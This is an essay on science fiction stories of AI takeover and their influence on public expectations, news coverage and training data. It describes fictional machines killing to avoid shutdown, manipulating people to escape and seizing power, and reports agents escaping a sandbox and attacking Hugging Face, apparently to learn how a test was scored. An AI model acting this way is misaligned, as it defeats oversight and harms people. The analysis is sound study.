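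Dihal's argument works well for a general-purpose servant, but many of the hopes don't require one. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and can't refuse to. The ship's computer in *Star Trek* can answer almost any question, yet it usually doesn't seem to want anything. The argument also depends on the machine choosing to rebel, but a machine could fail people by pursuing exactly the goal they gave it.

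### What the rebels want

Science fiction stories about machines taking over have changed less than the machines in them, but the machines' motives vary widely. Some want freedom, some want to stay switched on, and some are only doing their job.

Čapek's play, which gave robots their name, contains both the hope of ending poverty and the fear of takeover. Its robots are artificial people made from a substance like living flesh. The manager of the factory promises that they will soon produce so much that goods will cost nothing and poverty will disappear. The robots want nothing at first, but then one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more human, and they come to despise the idle people they work for. Governments have already armed robots to fight their wars. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands.

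Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), also wants to get out. Her inventor, Nathan, keeps her locked up and plans to replace her with a newer model. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind, but Nathan is really testing whether she can use Caleb to escape. She convinces Caleb that she cares for him, he sabotages the locks, and she leaves him trapped in the building. The audience never learns whether she felt anything for him. Of the machines in these films, Ava relies most on social skill, and she needs very little violence.

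HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills to avoid being switched off. After it reports a fault in a part that turns out to work, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it where they think it can't hear them, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, then refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, saying the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL acts this way because its orders to hide the mission's true purpose from the two men conflict with its basic task of giving accurate information.

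Skynet has a similar reason. According to the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to shut it down, and it launched the missiles to stop them. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines want energy. People have darkened the sky to cut off their solar power, so the machines farm human bodies for electricity and keep the minds busy with a simulation of ordinary life. (This is a bad plan, because a body gives off less energy than there was in its food.)

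In Isaac Asimov's story *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), a government computer called Multivac has to deal with everybody's problems. It wants to die, so it secretly manipulates a boy into trying to destroy it.

Asimov disliked the usual plot in which our creations rise against us, and he called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". He gave his robots three laws to prevent such a revolt. They must not injure a person or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, with the earlier laws taking priority. Dihal says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that the laws are a storytelling device, and that "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" People sometimes discuss them as if they were a safety proposal.

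In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the machines that manage the world economy obey the laws of robotics as they understand them. They conclude that humanity will come to harm without them, so they arrange small business failures that make their opponents lose their jobs. Nobody can tell any longer whether people are in charge.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, because it expects a machine without emotions to be less likely to start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles to make them restore it. People try to disarm the warheads in secret, but Colossus has been watching them. It finally announces that it will end war, famine and disease under its own absolute rule, which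 it sees as fulfilling its original task of preventing war.

### Machines worth living with

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a society that gets the benefits Colossus promised without the threats. Enormously intelligent computers called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds. Nobody is poor, and people live for centuries. Humans couldn't overrule the Minds, but anyone who dislikes the arrangement can leave. It isn't a takeover in the strict sense, because it doesn't happen against people's will. But the arrangement depends on the Minds remaining kind, and humans have no way to ensure that.

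In *Star Trek*, people remain in charge of intelligent machines. Its future Earth has no poverty, its ships' computers obey orders, and the android Data is a loyal officer. But the series also has the Borg, people who have been merged with machines and lost their individuality.

The film *Her* (2013) is more mixed. A lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that talks to him through an earpiece. She is funny and attentive, and she sorts out his email. He later learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. In the end, she and the other operating systems outgrow their owners and leave. They give their owners what they want for a while and never attack anyone, but the owners can't make them stay.

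### Is the fear Western?

In the University of Cambridge's *Always on my mind*, Dihal says Japan has a tradition of showing AI as a helper or carer, and links this to its ageing population. She says people in the West imagine AI as a humanoid like the Terminator. The standard Japanese example is Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952 and has a robot boy as its hero. Cave and colleagues mention evidence that people in Japan and South Korea feel much more positive than Britons about having AI as a friend.

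The contrast between friendly Japanese robots and threatening Western ones is too simple. R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and WALL-E are as lovable as any Japanese robot, while some of the robots in *Astro Boy* rebel after people mistreat them. In *Ghost in the Shell*, a spying program created by a Japanese government agency escapes and asks for political asylum.

Attitudes don't follow the contrast very well either. In a 2007 study, Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their attitudes to robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the ranking may not hold for the general public, but the study is still a good reason not to infer a nation's attitudes from its most famous cartoon.

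Research on these stories is also biased. Bode (2024) points out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that most of it has sorted stories into types, especially stories from English-speaking countries. A better test would compare large samples of popular and obscure stories from each country, using the same categories.

### How the films differ from the researchers' argument

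People who warn about a takeover often have to explain that they don't mean *The Terminator*. The table compares that film and its first sequel with the argument of researchers such as Bostrom and Russell, and with the two older films closest to that argument.

| | *The Terminator* | HAL and Colossus | The researchers' argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To survive | To do the job people gave it | Almost any goal, with survival and power as means |
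| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware, then attacks | Uncertain for HAL, irrelevant for Colossus | Not needed |
| Body | Humanoid killers and flying machines | A spaceship, or a mountain and its missiles | Not needed, since a machine can hire or deceive people |
| Warning signs | Hardly any | Several, but people react too late | Perhaps few, if the machine behaves well until it is strong |
| Length of conflict | About three decades | Short | Perhaps very short, or no open conflict |
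| Chance of human victory | Good, since people win the war | Bowman wins, Colossus's makers lose | Poor once a hostile superintelligence exists |

The usual dismissal of science fiction as unrealistic is fair when applied to robot wars. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at Caltech, who called many of the ways AI kills people in films "completely ludicrous", though he accepted that AI could do a lot of harm in other ways. A superintelligence that wanted people dead would have little reason to build metal skeletons and send them out with guns. According to the Royal Society, such robots appear because film and television need bodies on screen, and the easiest way to put a machine into a human drama is to give it human form.

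The dismissal is less fair to HAL, whose behaviour in *2001* is quite orderly. HAL can't complete the mission if the crew disconnect it, so it stops them, much as Russell's robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. The director Stanley Kubrick saw HAL differently, and while making the film he worried that IBM, which he had consulted, might not know it was about "a psychotic computer". Slate's *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017) describes HAL as a sentient computer that malfunctions and then does whatever it thinks necessary to avoid a shutdown. The argument requires only that a machine act to avoid a shutdown, which it could do without being sentient or malfunctioning.

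The film never explains HAL's false fault report, so its motive is open to other readings. HAL could be covering up a mistake, and it says it is afraid as Bowman disconnects it. The story also fits poorly with the claim that people couldn't win, since one man beats HAL with an emergency airlock and a small hand tool.

The machine in *Colossus* is a closer match to the researchers' argument. It has a goal that sounded sensible to the people who set it, it acquires more power to achieve that goal, and its designers discover the problem when they can no longer correct it. It spots the attempt to disarm it and waits for the right moment to respond. However, the government gives Colossus control of the missiles on its first day, so the film skips one of the most disputed parts of the argument, which is how a machine would get that kind of power. Narayanan and Kapoor want engineers to deny AI systems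 dangerous powers, and they could use the film as an example of what not to do.

Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) listed the lessons about AI in films and television and matched them with the goals in researchers' manifestos. For example, it paired the lesson that AI will try to subjugate us with the goal of aligning a general AI's aims with ours. One person did the matching, so someone else might match them differently. Still, the matches suggest that a silly plot can point to a real research problem.

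### Why a good story is a poor forecast

A film could get the danger roughly right and still mislead people about how likely it is. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) calls one source of error the "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of those that make good stories, because they feel familiar. Bostrom's counterexample is a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. It "wouldn't be much fun to watch", but this outcome may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

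His own example of a machine disaster has too little story for a full-length film. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom suggests raising our estimates for boring outcomes and lowering them for exciting ones. He thinks this might increase our estimate of the total risk of extinction, because sudden disasters get too little attention now, but it could also reduce it. A future in which AI spreads slowly through offices, breaks now and then and improves somewhat every year would be at least as dull on screen as sudden extinction, and it is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The bias toward exciting stories is a reason to distrust predictions of both war with machines and utopia, but it doesn't help us choose among the dull futures. Bostrom also presented the influence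 of fiction as a supposition, not a finding.

Yudkowsky objects to starting from stories at all. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explains the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong, *generalization from fictional evidence*, credits him with naming the mistake in a 2003 talk.

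One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a storyteller has to commit to details. A forecaster can give three possibilities and admit to not knowing which is right, but a novelist has to choose one. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, just as each added premise makes the takeover argument less certain. Asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* makes a long list of details seem as likely as not. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the work is finding out which possibilities deserve discussion, and that people skip this work when they start with the film.

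Yudkowsky also noticed that people treat films as if they were history. When he raised the subject of very intelligent machines, people would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though it had happened on another planet. Audiences clearly don't believe the film, since nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He admits to making the same mistake. Someone once cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional person.

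The same objection could also be made to Yudkowsky and his allies, since Bostrom's paperclip maker and Russell's coffee robot are imaginary too. But Russell uses the robot to illustrate an argument that doesn't depend on it. He states his assumptions and draws a conclusion, and anyone can check whether it follows or change the numbers. A claim supported only by events in a film has no such argument behind it.

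Science fiction can be helpful when used with the same care. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar who helped lead the Cambridge research, calls it a vast body of thought experiments and says people should treat it as "an important dataset". It is good evidence of what people have imagined but poor evidence of what machines do. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories let the public examine a scenario openly, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider fears that sounded far-fetched at first.

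### "That's just science fiction"

People who worry about a takeover are the most likely to hear this objection, which is Yudkowsky's mistake in reverse. A plot isn't evidence for or against something happening. H. G. Wells published a novel about a time machine in 1895 and one about atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs turned out to be possible. Readers in 1914 would have had to ask a physicist which was possible, since both were in novels.

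An observation should raise someone's estimate of a danger only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. James Cameron had the same reasons to make *The Terminator* in 1984 whether or not machines would eventually take over, so the film's existence shouldn't change anyone's estimate of that danger.

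## Does science fiction change what people expect of AI?

*The Terminator* could lead people to believe that machines will take over, even though it is no evidence that they will. The Royal Society warned that exaggerated fears about AI, along with too many portrayals of it as humanoid robots, can affect public confidence and might have consequences for funding and regulation. Bode noted more cautiously that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public at all.

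The question is hard to answer partly because "influence" can mean several things. A film could change someone's attitude (whether she supports or opposes AI), her expectations (what she thinks likely), or her imagination (what she can picture, likely or not). A woman who has seen *The Matrix* might be able to describe a machine dictatorship in detail, think there is almost no chance of one, and want the government to spend more on AI research.

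Most researchers have measured attitudes and found little sign that science fiction turns people against AI. Science fiction fans are often more enthusiastic about new technology than other people. The genre's influence on how people imagine AI seems clearer, although the main evidence is a small set of interviews.

### Cultivation and transportation

Cultivation is the theory that repeated exposure to the same kind of message gradually shapes what people believe about the world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s from research on American television, which showed far more violence than most viewers encountered in their own lives. They found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of encountering violence than light viewers did. By the same reasoning, a person who has watched many films about rebellious machines may come to expect intelligent machines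 to rebel.

Gerbner applied cultivation theory to television as a whole, but later researchers have applied it to single genres. The theory makes no firm prediction for science fiction, because regular viewers see friendly machines such as the android Data and WALL-E as well as hostile ones such as HAL and Skynet, and could become either more afraid of AI or fonder of it.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Absorbed readers are busy following the story, so they are less inclined to argue with it. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this with a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

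An outlandish setting may weaken a story's influence on what people believe. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world. They relied less on information from fantastic stories than on information from everyday ones. A spaceship or a dragon may remind readers that the author made things up.

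### Do people who watch more fear AI more?

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found that people who had seen more robot films tended to have less negative attitudes to robots, the opposite of what we would expect if the films made people afraid. They asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect linear decrease. Squaring it gives 0.08, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

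The list included *The Terminator* and *2001*, neither of which had a detectable link to attitudes on its own. Three films with likeable robots, including *WALL-E*, were linked to slightly warmer attitudes.

These findings don't show that the films made people warmer toward robots. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction probably liked technology in the first place. Suppose that 100 people love technology and 100 don't, and that 60 of the first group and 20 of the second watch a lot of science fiction. Then 60 of the 80 heavy viewers (75%) love technology, compared with 40 of the 120 light viewers (33%), even though no film has changed anyone's mind. Age or occupation could create a similar gap by affecting both what people watch and what they think of robots.

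Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for such differences and by interviewing the same people twice. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did both in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, then checked whether people who watched more science fiction changed their attitudes more than similar people who started with the same score.

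Researchers found no overall effect from watching science fiction. People who watched it nearly every day were about 0.06 points more supportive than people who rarely watched it, give or take 0.2. People who followed technology news nearly every day were 0.3 points more supportive than people who rarely followed it.

Brewer and colleagues found some sign that the near-zero average hid opposite effects in different groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch the genre. But among the fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues had predicted the first pattern, because news about AI was mostly positive and might make the friendly machines in films seem more believable.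 They had not predicted the second, and suggest that frightening machines make better topics of conversation. Together, these combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in support, so they are little more than interesting leads.

Six months is also a short time for testing cultivation. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at 14 may have formed her view of AI decades before the first interview, and a survey that measures change since March would miss that. But people who watched more science fiction weren't significantly more or less supportive of AI in March either, which partly answers this objection.

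Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, while 48% gave general answers such as "robots" and "computers". Regular viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger that could get out of control.

In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, frequent viewers of science fiction were also more supportive of two stranger technologies: uploading human minds to computers and terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. They were more supportive of mind uploading even though television has shown uploaded minds suffering horribly, as in an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps them as prisoners and servants. They also thought terraforming was somewhat more likely, but not mind uploading.

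The same survey asked viewers how immersed they felt. Those who felt more immersed thought both technologies more likely, as transportation theory predicts. But people who rarely watched science fiction automatically got an immersion score of zero, so the score partly measures how much people watch. Everyone answered only once, and neither technology is AI, so the survey only indirectly supports the idea that films change what people expect of AI.

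*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States about AI in real life and on screen. People who thought films, television and games showed AI realistically were more likely to believe in apocalyptic robots or in AI as an emotional partner. The belief could easily have come first, since someone who already expects a robot apocalypse is likely to find a film about one realistic.

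Another result from Nader and colleagues' survey suggests that audiences don't believe everything they see on screen. Machines with feelings are common in films, yet few respondents thought AI could feel emotion. Most thought it could replace human jobs.

### An old thief and his robot

An experiment avoids the problem with fans because people are assigned at random to what they watch. Appel and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, a film about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 students watched a film about journalists interviewing a man who says he is building a time machine. Both groups then answered questions about robots that care for the elderly, and did so again online about two weeks later.

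The students who had seen the robot had a much clearer idea of what such machines could do. They scored a point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were only slightly more willing to use one, by 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 points later, and differences that small could easily be chance in groups of this size.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film can lead to greater acceptance of robots, by an indirect route. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more on a scale of how well care robots fitted the student's own outlook, and each point on that scale went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying the steps gives the size of the indirect effect:

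1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30

The study's weakness is that it randomly assigned only the film each student saw. The other two steps are correlations, which students' existing attitudes could explain. A student who already liked the idea of care robots would say both that they fitted her outlook and that she would use one, whatever film she had just watched.

The total difference of 0.16 is the better measure of whether the film made people keener on robots. Its margin of error runs from about −0.3 to +0.7, so the film could have made students moderately keener or slightly less keen. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also put people off. For example, someone who has never thought about a robot lifting her grandmother out of the bath may like the idea less once she can picture it.

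Transportation, or absorption in a story, doesn't explain much of the films' effects. The two films were about equally absorbing, and the effects were no stronger among the more absorbed students, although 56 people are too few to rule out a difference.

### Killer robots

The robot in *Robot and Frank* is a friendly companion, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have a more negative effect. But experiments with full-length takeover films are scarce. One obstacle is finding people who don't already know the story. Appel and colleagues had to exclude six students who had seen or heard of one of their two films, even though both films were fairly obscure. The same rule might exclude almost everyone from a study of *The Terminator*.

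Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which some people saw images of Skynet or of Ultron, the murderous AI from the *Avengers* films, and others saw helpful robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing image with a text about AI getting out of control, and highest among those who saw a friendly robot with a text about progress. The combination of picture and text seems to have mattered, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of the films themselves.

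In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on public support for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters complain that the phrase uses science fiction to scare the public. Young and Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and report on the political science site Good Authority that the phrase made no significant difference to support for the weapons. They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about the weapons and half afterwards. Being reminded of the films first had no significant effect on support in the sample as a whole.

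People who had seen a great deal of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, especially if they were asked about films first. The effect of question order is the more convincing finding because the order was assigned at random. It suggests that thinking about the films affected how keen fans answered. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance, so the test is worth repeating.

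The result doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys in which fans were friendlier to technology, because a person can like robots and still oppose arming them. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their opinions in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction as a reason for concern. Most gave moral or practical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

Surveys that ask people to react to familiar stories can't separate the influence of fiction from that of everything else those people know. In a British survey, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal found that a quarter of people thought AI meant robots. Only two of the eight hopes and fears they presented, an easier life and a longer life, produced more excitement than concern. Films may have contributed to this anxiety, but someone who has never seen a science fiction film could also worry when told that AI might make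 her redundant.

### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, asking separately about what they imagined and what they expected. They interviewed 30 students before ChatGPT came out, between October 2021 and April 2022, and 30 after, between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

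The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future involving AI and robots, without worrying about how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

The students easily imagined disasters. One described a world in flames, with people fighting robots and then living under a robot dictatorship. He added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students sometimes named a film instead of describing a future. When asked for a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!", and could assume the interviewer would know what she meant.

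Most students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but usually said so only briefly. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer, without describing how anyone would live. By far the most common theme was ease, often in the form of a better version of something they already knew, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a house that obeys spoken commands. Some students did describe a good future in detail, but very few of them drew on science fiction. The only films students mentioned as positive were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, and none is about a society without serious problems.

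| | Bad futures | Good futures |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | War with robots, machine rule, people with no purpose | Help at home, better healthcare, safer work |
| Where students found it | Mostly films and series, often second-hand | Current technology, news, conversation, their own ideas |
| Usual level of detail | Vivid, with a plot | Brief or abstract |
| Distance from the present | Often 100 to 200 years | Close to today |
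| How likely they thought it | Unlikely in its extreme form | Fairly likely if modest |

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to people having ready-made plots for disaster from science fiction, with turning points and familiar characters, but nothing comparable for a good future.

People can learn the plots of science fiction films without watching them. In interviews with 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without a prompt, although 45 said they didn't like it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another knew about machine takeovers from friends and from jokes on the internet. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it spontaneously. They may still be right, since people can mention a film because it is a convenient example. A survey that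 counts only the films people have seen will miss those who know the plots secondhand. If many non-viewers know the plots, comparing them with viewers will show little difference even when the plots affect what people expect of AI.

Only 11% of the Americans in Brewer and colleagues' survey mentioned science fiction. The contrast with the Hungarian interviews probably has more to do with the questions than with the people. The Americans gave one short answer about AI, while the Hungarians talked for 30 to 60 minutes, and the interviewers asked them to imagine an extreme future with robots in it, the subject of most robot films.

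### A milder version of the film

The students mostly didn't expect the disasters they described. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and nearly all the others thought it exaggerated a real problem. For example, they thought people might become too dependent on machines or lose some control over them, but they didn't expect machines to enslave humanity. Several pointed out that films need conflict to attract an audience.

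Other research on how people use fiction fits with this. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes a study of how students used films, magazines and textbooks to think about human genetics. The students treated all three critically, and "found facts in fictions and fictions in facts".

Some of the Budapest students seem to have become more positive about AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative. A film can also make AI seem unreal. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a member of the public who had first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films said that it had represented "a fantasy world" to them.

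Fiction probably influences what people expect of AI, but indirectly. Bostrom worried that films might make exciting futures seem more likely than they are. The students corrected for this, at least in part, but they may not have corrected enough. Someone who starts from a robot war and tones it down may end up expecting a small robot rebellion in 150 years, when the real danger, if there is one, might come sooner and involve no robots. Psychology experiments have repeatedly shown that people who adjust from a starting number tend to stop too close to it, even when they know the number is arbitrary. The students may have stayed too close to film plots in a similar way, although Vicsek and Pinter didn't test this.

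### After ChatGPT

Many students in the first round of interviews had never used an advanced AI system. Some mentioned Siri but didn't consider it real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future.

By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films. They talked more about false information, lost jobs and whether AI would make fair decisions. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that a machine wouldn't match human creativity in the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some worried that AI was already taking over artistic work.

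Some students thought that using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films were. Others found the films more plausible after using one, and wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so fluently.

Using chatbots also gave students new ideas for good futures, but modest ones. Someone who has used ChatGPT for an essay can easily imagine a better ChatGPT, but that is a much smaller change than an end to poverty. Many students still found it hard to picture the future at all.

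Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each round, so they couldn't track how any one student's views changed. News coverage of AI also increased greatly over those three years. Chatbots are a likely cause of the shift, especially since several students said their own views had changed as AI became part of daily life, but 30 interviews in each round can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of reading about it.

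### Are films to blame for the gap?

Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that their sample was small and unrepresentative. The students were young, educated and urban, so they may be less afraid of AI than average. They may also have seen more stories about grim futures than older people. All the science fiction they mentioned was Western, so the results might be different in Japan, for example.

A more basic problem is that the interviews don't show what caused the gap. More than half the students said that the bad future was easier to describe, and those students generally attributed this to the supply of films and stories. But perhaps the films are bleak because disasters are easier to imagine. A war is a single event with a beginning and an end, while a good society needs thousands of things to go right at once, most of them boring to describe. Readers already preferred Dante's *Inferno* to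 his *Paradiso* before films existed.

Researchers could test the explanation by giving half of a group a detailed, hopeful story about AI and then asking everyone to imagine a good future. If the readers gave more detailed answers, even about things that weren't in the story, a lack of hopeful stories would look like a cause. Researchers could also ask people to imagine good and bad futures for farming or transport that don't involve AI. If the gap in detail between good and bad futures were just as wide there, robot films couldn't be the main reason for it.

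Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically, because people who can picture only what they want to avoid will argue about preventing harm and leave others to decide what AI should be for. One remedy they suggest is "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention a Future of Life Institute contest for stories set in a plausible, good 2045. But they warn that a future described as good for everyone may mostly suit rich countries or technology companies.

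Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2024), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, also think that important stories about AI are missing. They want more realistic ones, while Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious hopeful ones. Some of the experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought that vivid stories about superintelligence were distracting people from more pressing problems.

The interviews don't show that people need a detailed picture of a good future before they will work for one. Americans' most common hope for AI is that it will cure diseases, which is easy to imagine. Anyone who has watched a parent forget her children's names knows what a cure for Alzheimer's would mean. A detailed picture may matter more for ending poverty, because that would change who works, who owns the machines and who pays for everyone else, and people are unlikely to agree on those questions if they have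 never pictured the answers.

### Stories in the training data

Stories about hostile AI may also affect the machines themselves. Language models learn from text that includes novels, film summaries and essays about takeover, so a model might pick up the idea that AI systems betray people and act on it. Tice and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training fairly small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Models given extra documents about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often in written test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. The further training that developers use to make chatbots helpful weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Because the researchers controlled what each model learned from, this is much better causal evidence than anyone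 has for the effect of films on people. But they used artificial documents, not novels or screenplays, and choosing an answer in a test is very different from attacking a company. The experiment makes it plausible that fiction contributes a little to bad behaviour in AI systems, but it can't show how much, or whether removing *The Terminator* from a leading model's training data would make any difference.

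## How do the press, companies and politicians use the two pictures?

Few people have read Bostrom or Russell. Most hear about cures and takeover from journalists, companies that build AI or politicians, all of whom can gain from a vivid story. News coverage has been more hopeful, and has focused more on everyday harms, than its best-known headlines suggest. The charge that companies use fear as advertising is partly right. Two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers before signing orders on the subject, but there is a good case for only one of the films having influenced policy.

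### What the news has covered

Optimistic articles about AI in the New York Times outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one between 1986 and 2016, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers rated each paragraph as optimistic or pessimistic and marked any specific hopes and fears it contained.

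Fast and Horvitz found that fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of articles about AI after the 1980s, while hopes for healthcare also rose. The tripling is based on small numbers, since their readers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years. The researchers counted a mention even if just one of the three readers saw it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were false alarms. Films were also part of the measurements, because the researchers used Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples when they described loss of control.

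More recent coverage has concentrated on other harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles published on news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 12,385 that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven kinds. Of the American articles, 37% covered damage to jobs, equality, culture or the environment, 31% covered deliberate misuse, and 20% covered safety problems, failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. That last group includes ordinary malfunctions as well as takeover, so takeover's own share must be smaller.

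*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) counted existential risk separately and found it in 6.7% of the North American coverage sampled and 9.0% of the European coverage. Risks to society appeared in about half of the North American coverage.

Outlets with different politics also worry about different kinds of misuse. Allaham and colleagues found that 43% of articles in strongly right-leaning American outlets covered misuse, often by a government or company accused of making AI "woke". Left-leaning outlets covered misuse in 36% of articles and worried more about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. These figures exclude paywalled articles. They also end almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the balance may have changed.

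Two other studies found a fairly sober press. *Disappointment or hype?* reports that three leading American dailies wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. Their coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its makers or sellers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found a recurring assumption that AI's advance is inevitable even though nobody knows where it will lead.

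Someone who accepts that assumption will ask what AI is going to do to us, and may never ask whether anyone should build it. But not everyone accepts the assumption. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, along with interviews with AI professionals, and identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the central debates.

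### "Skynet Day"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The next day became known as "Skynet Day", according to an AP article on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station. The writer thought *The Terminator*, which was pure speculation when it came out, now looked "more like a forecast".

The name made it immediately clear that a system had escaped from where its makers meant to keep it and had attacked somebody without being told to. Readers could understand this even if they had never heard of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test software.

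The name Skynet was a poor guide to almost everything else. Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks to save itself, while the most common reason OpenAI's agents gave for joining the attack was to find out how a test was scored. Asking why the isolation failed and why OpenAI hadn't noticed would have been more useful than asking whether the machine had become self-aware, which is the question the name suggests.

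The AP writer warned that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", but the same article went on to discuss Lavender and Gospel, software that the Israeli military has used to suggest targets for attack. The military says its analysts examine those suggestions independently. Using the name Skynet for both this software and the agents in July makes two problems sound like one. Critics of Lavender object to how people use a machine that does what they ask, whereas the agents did something nobody had asked for. Better containment would help with runaway agents but not with badly chosen targets.

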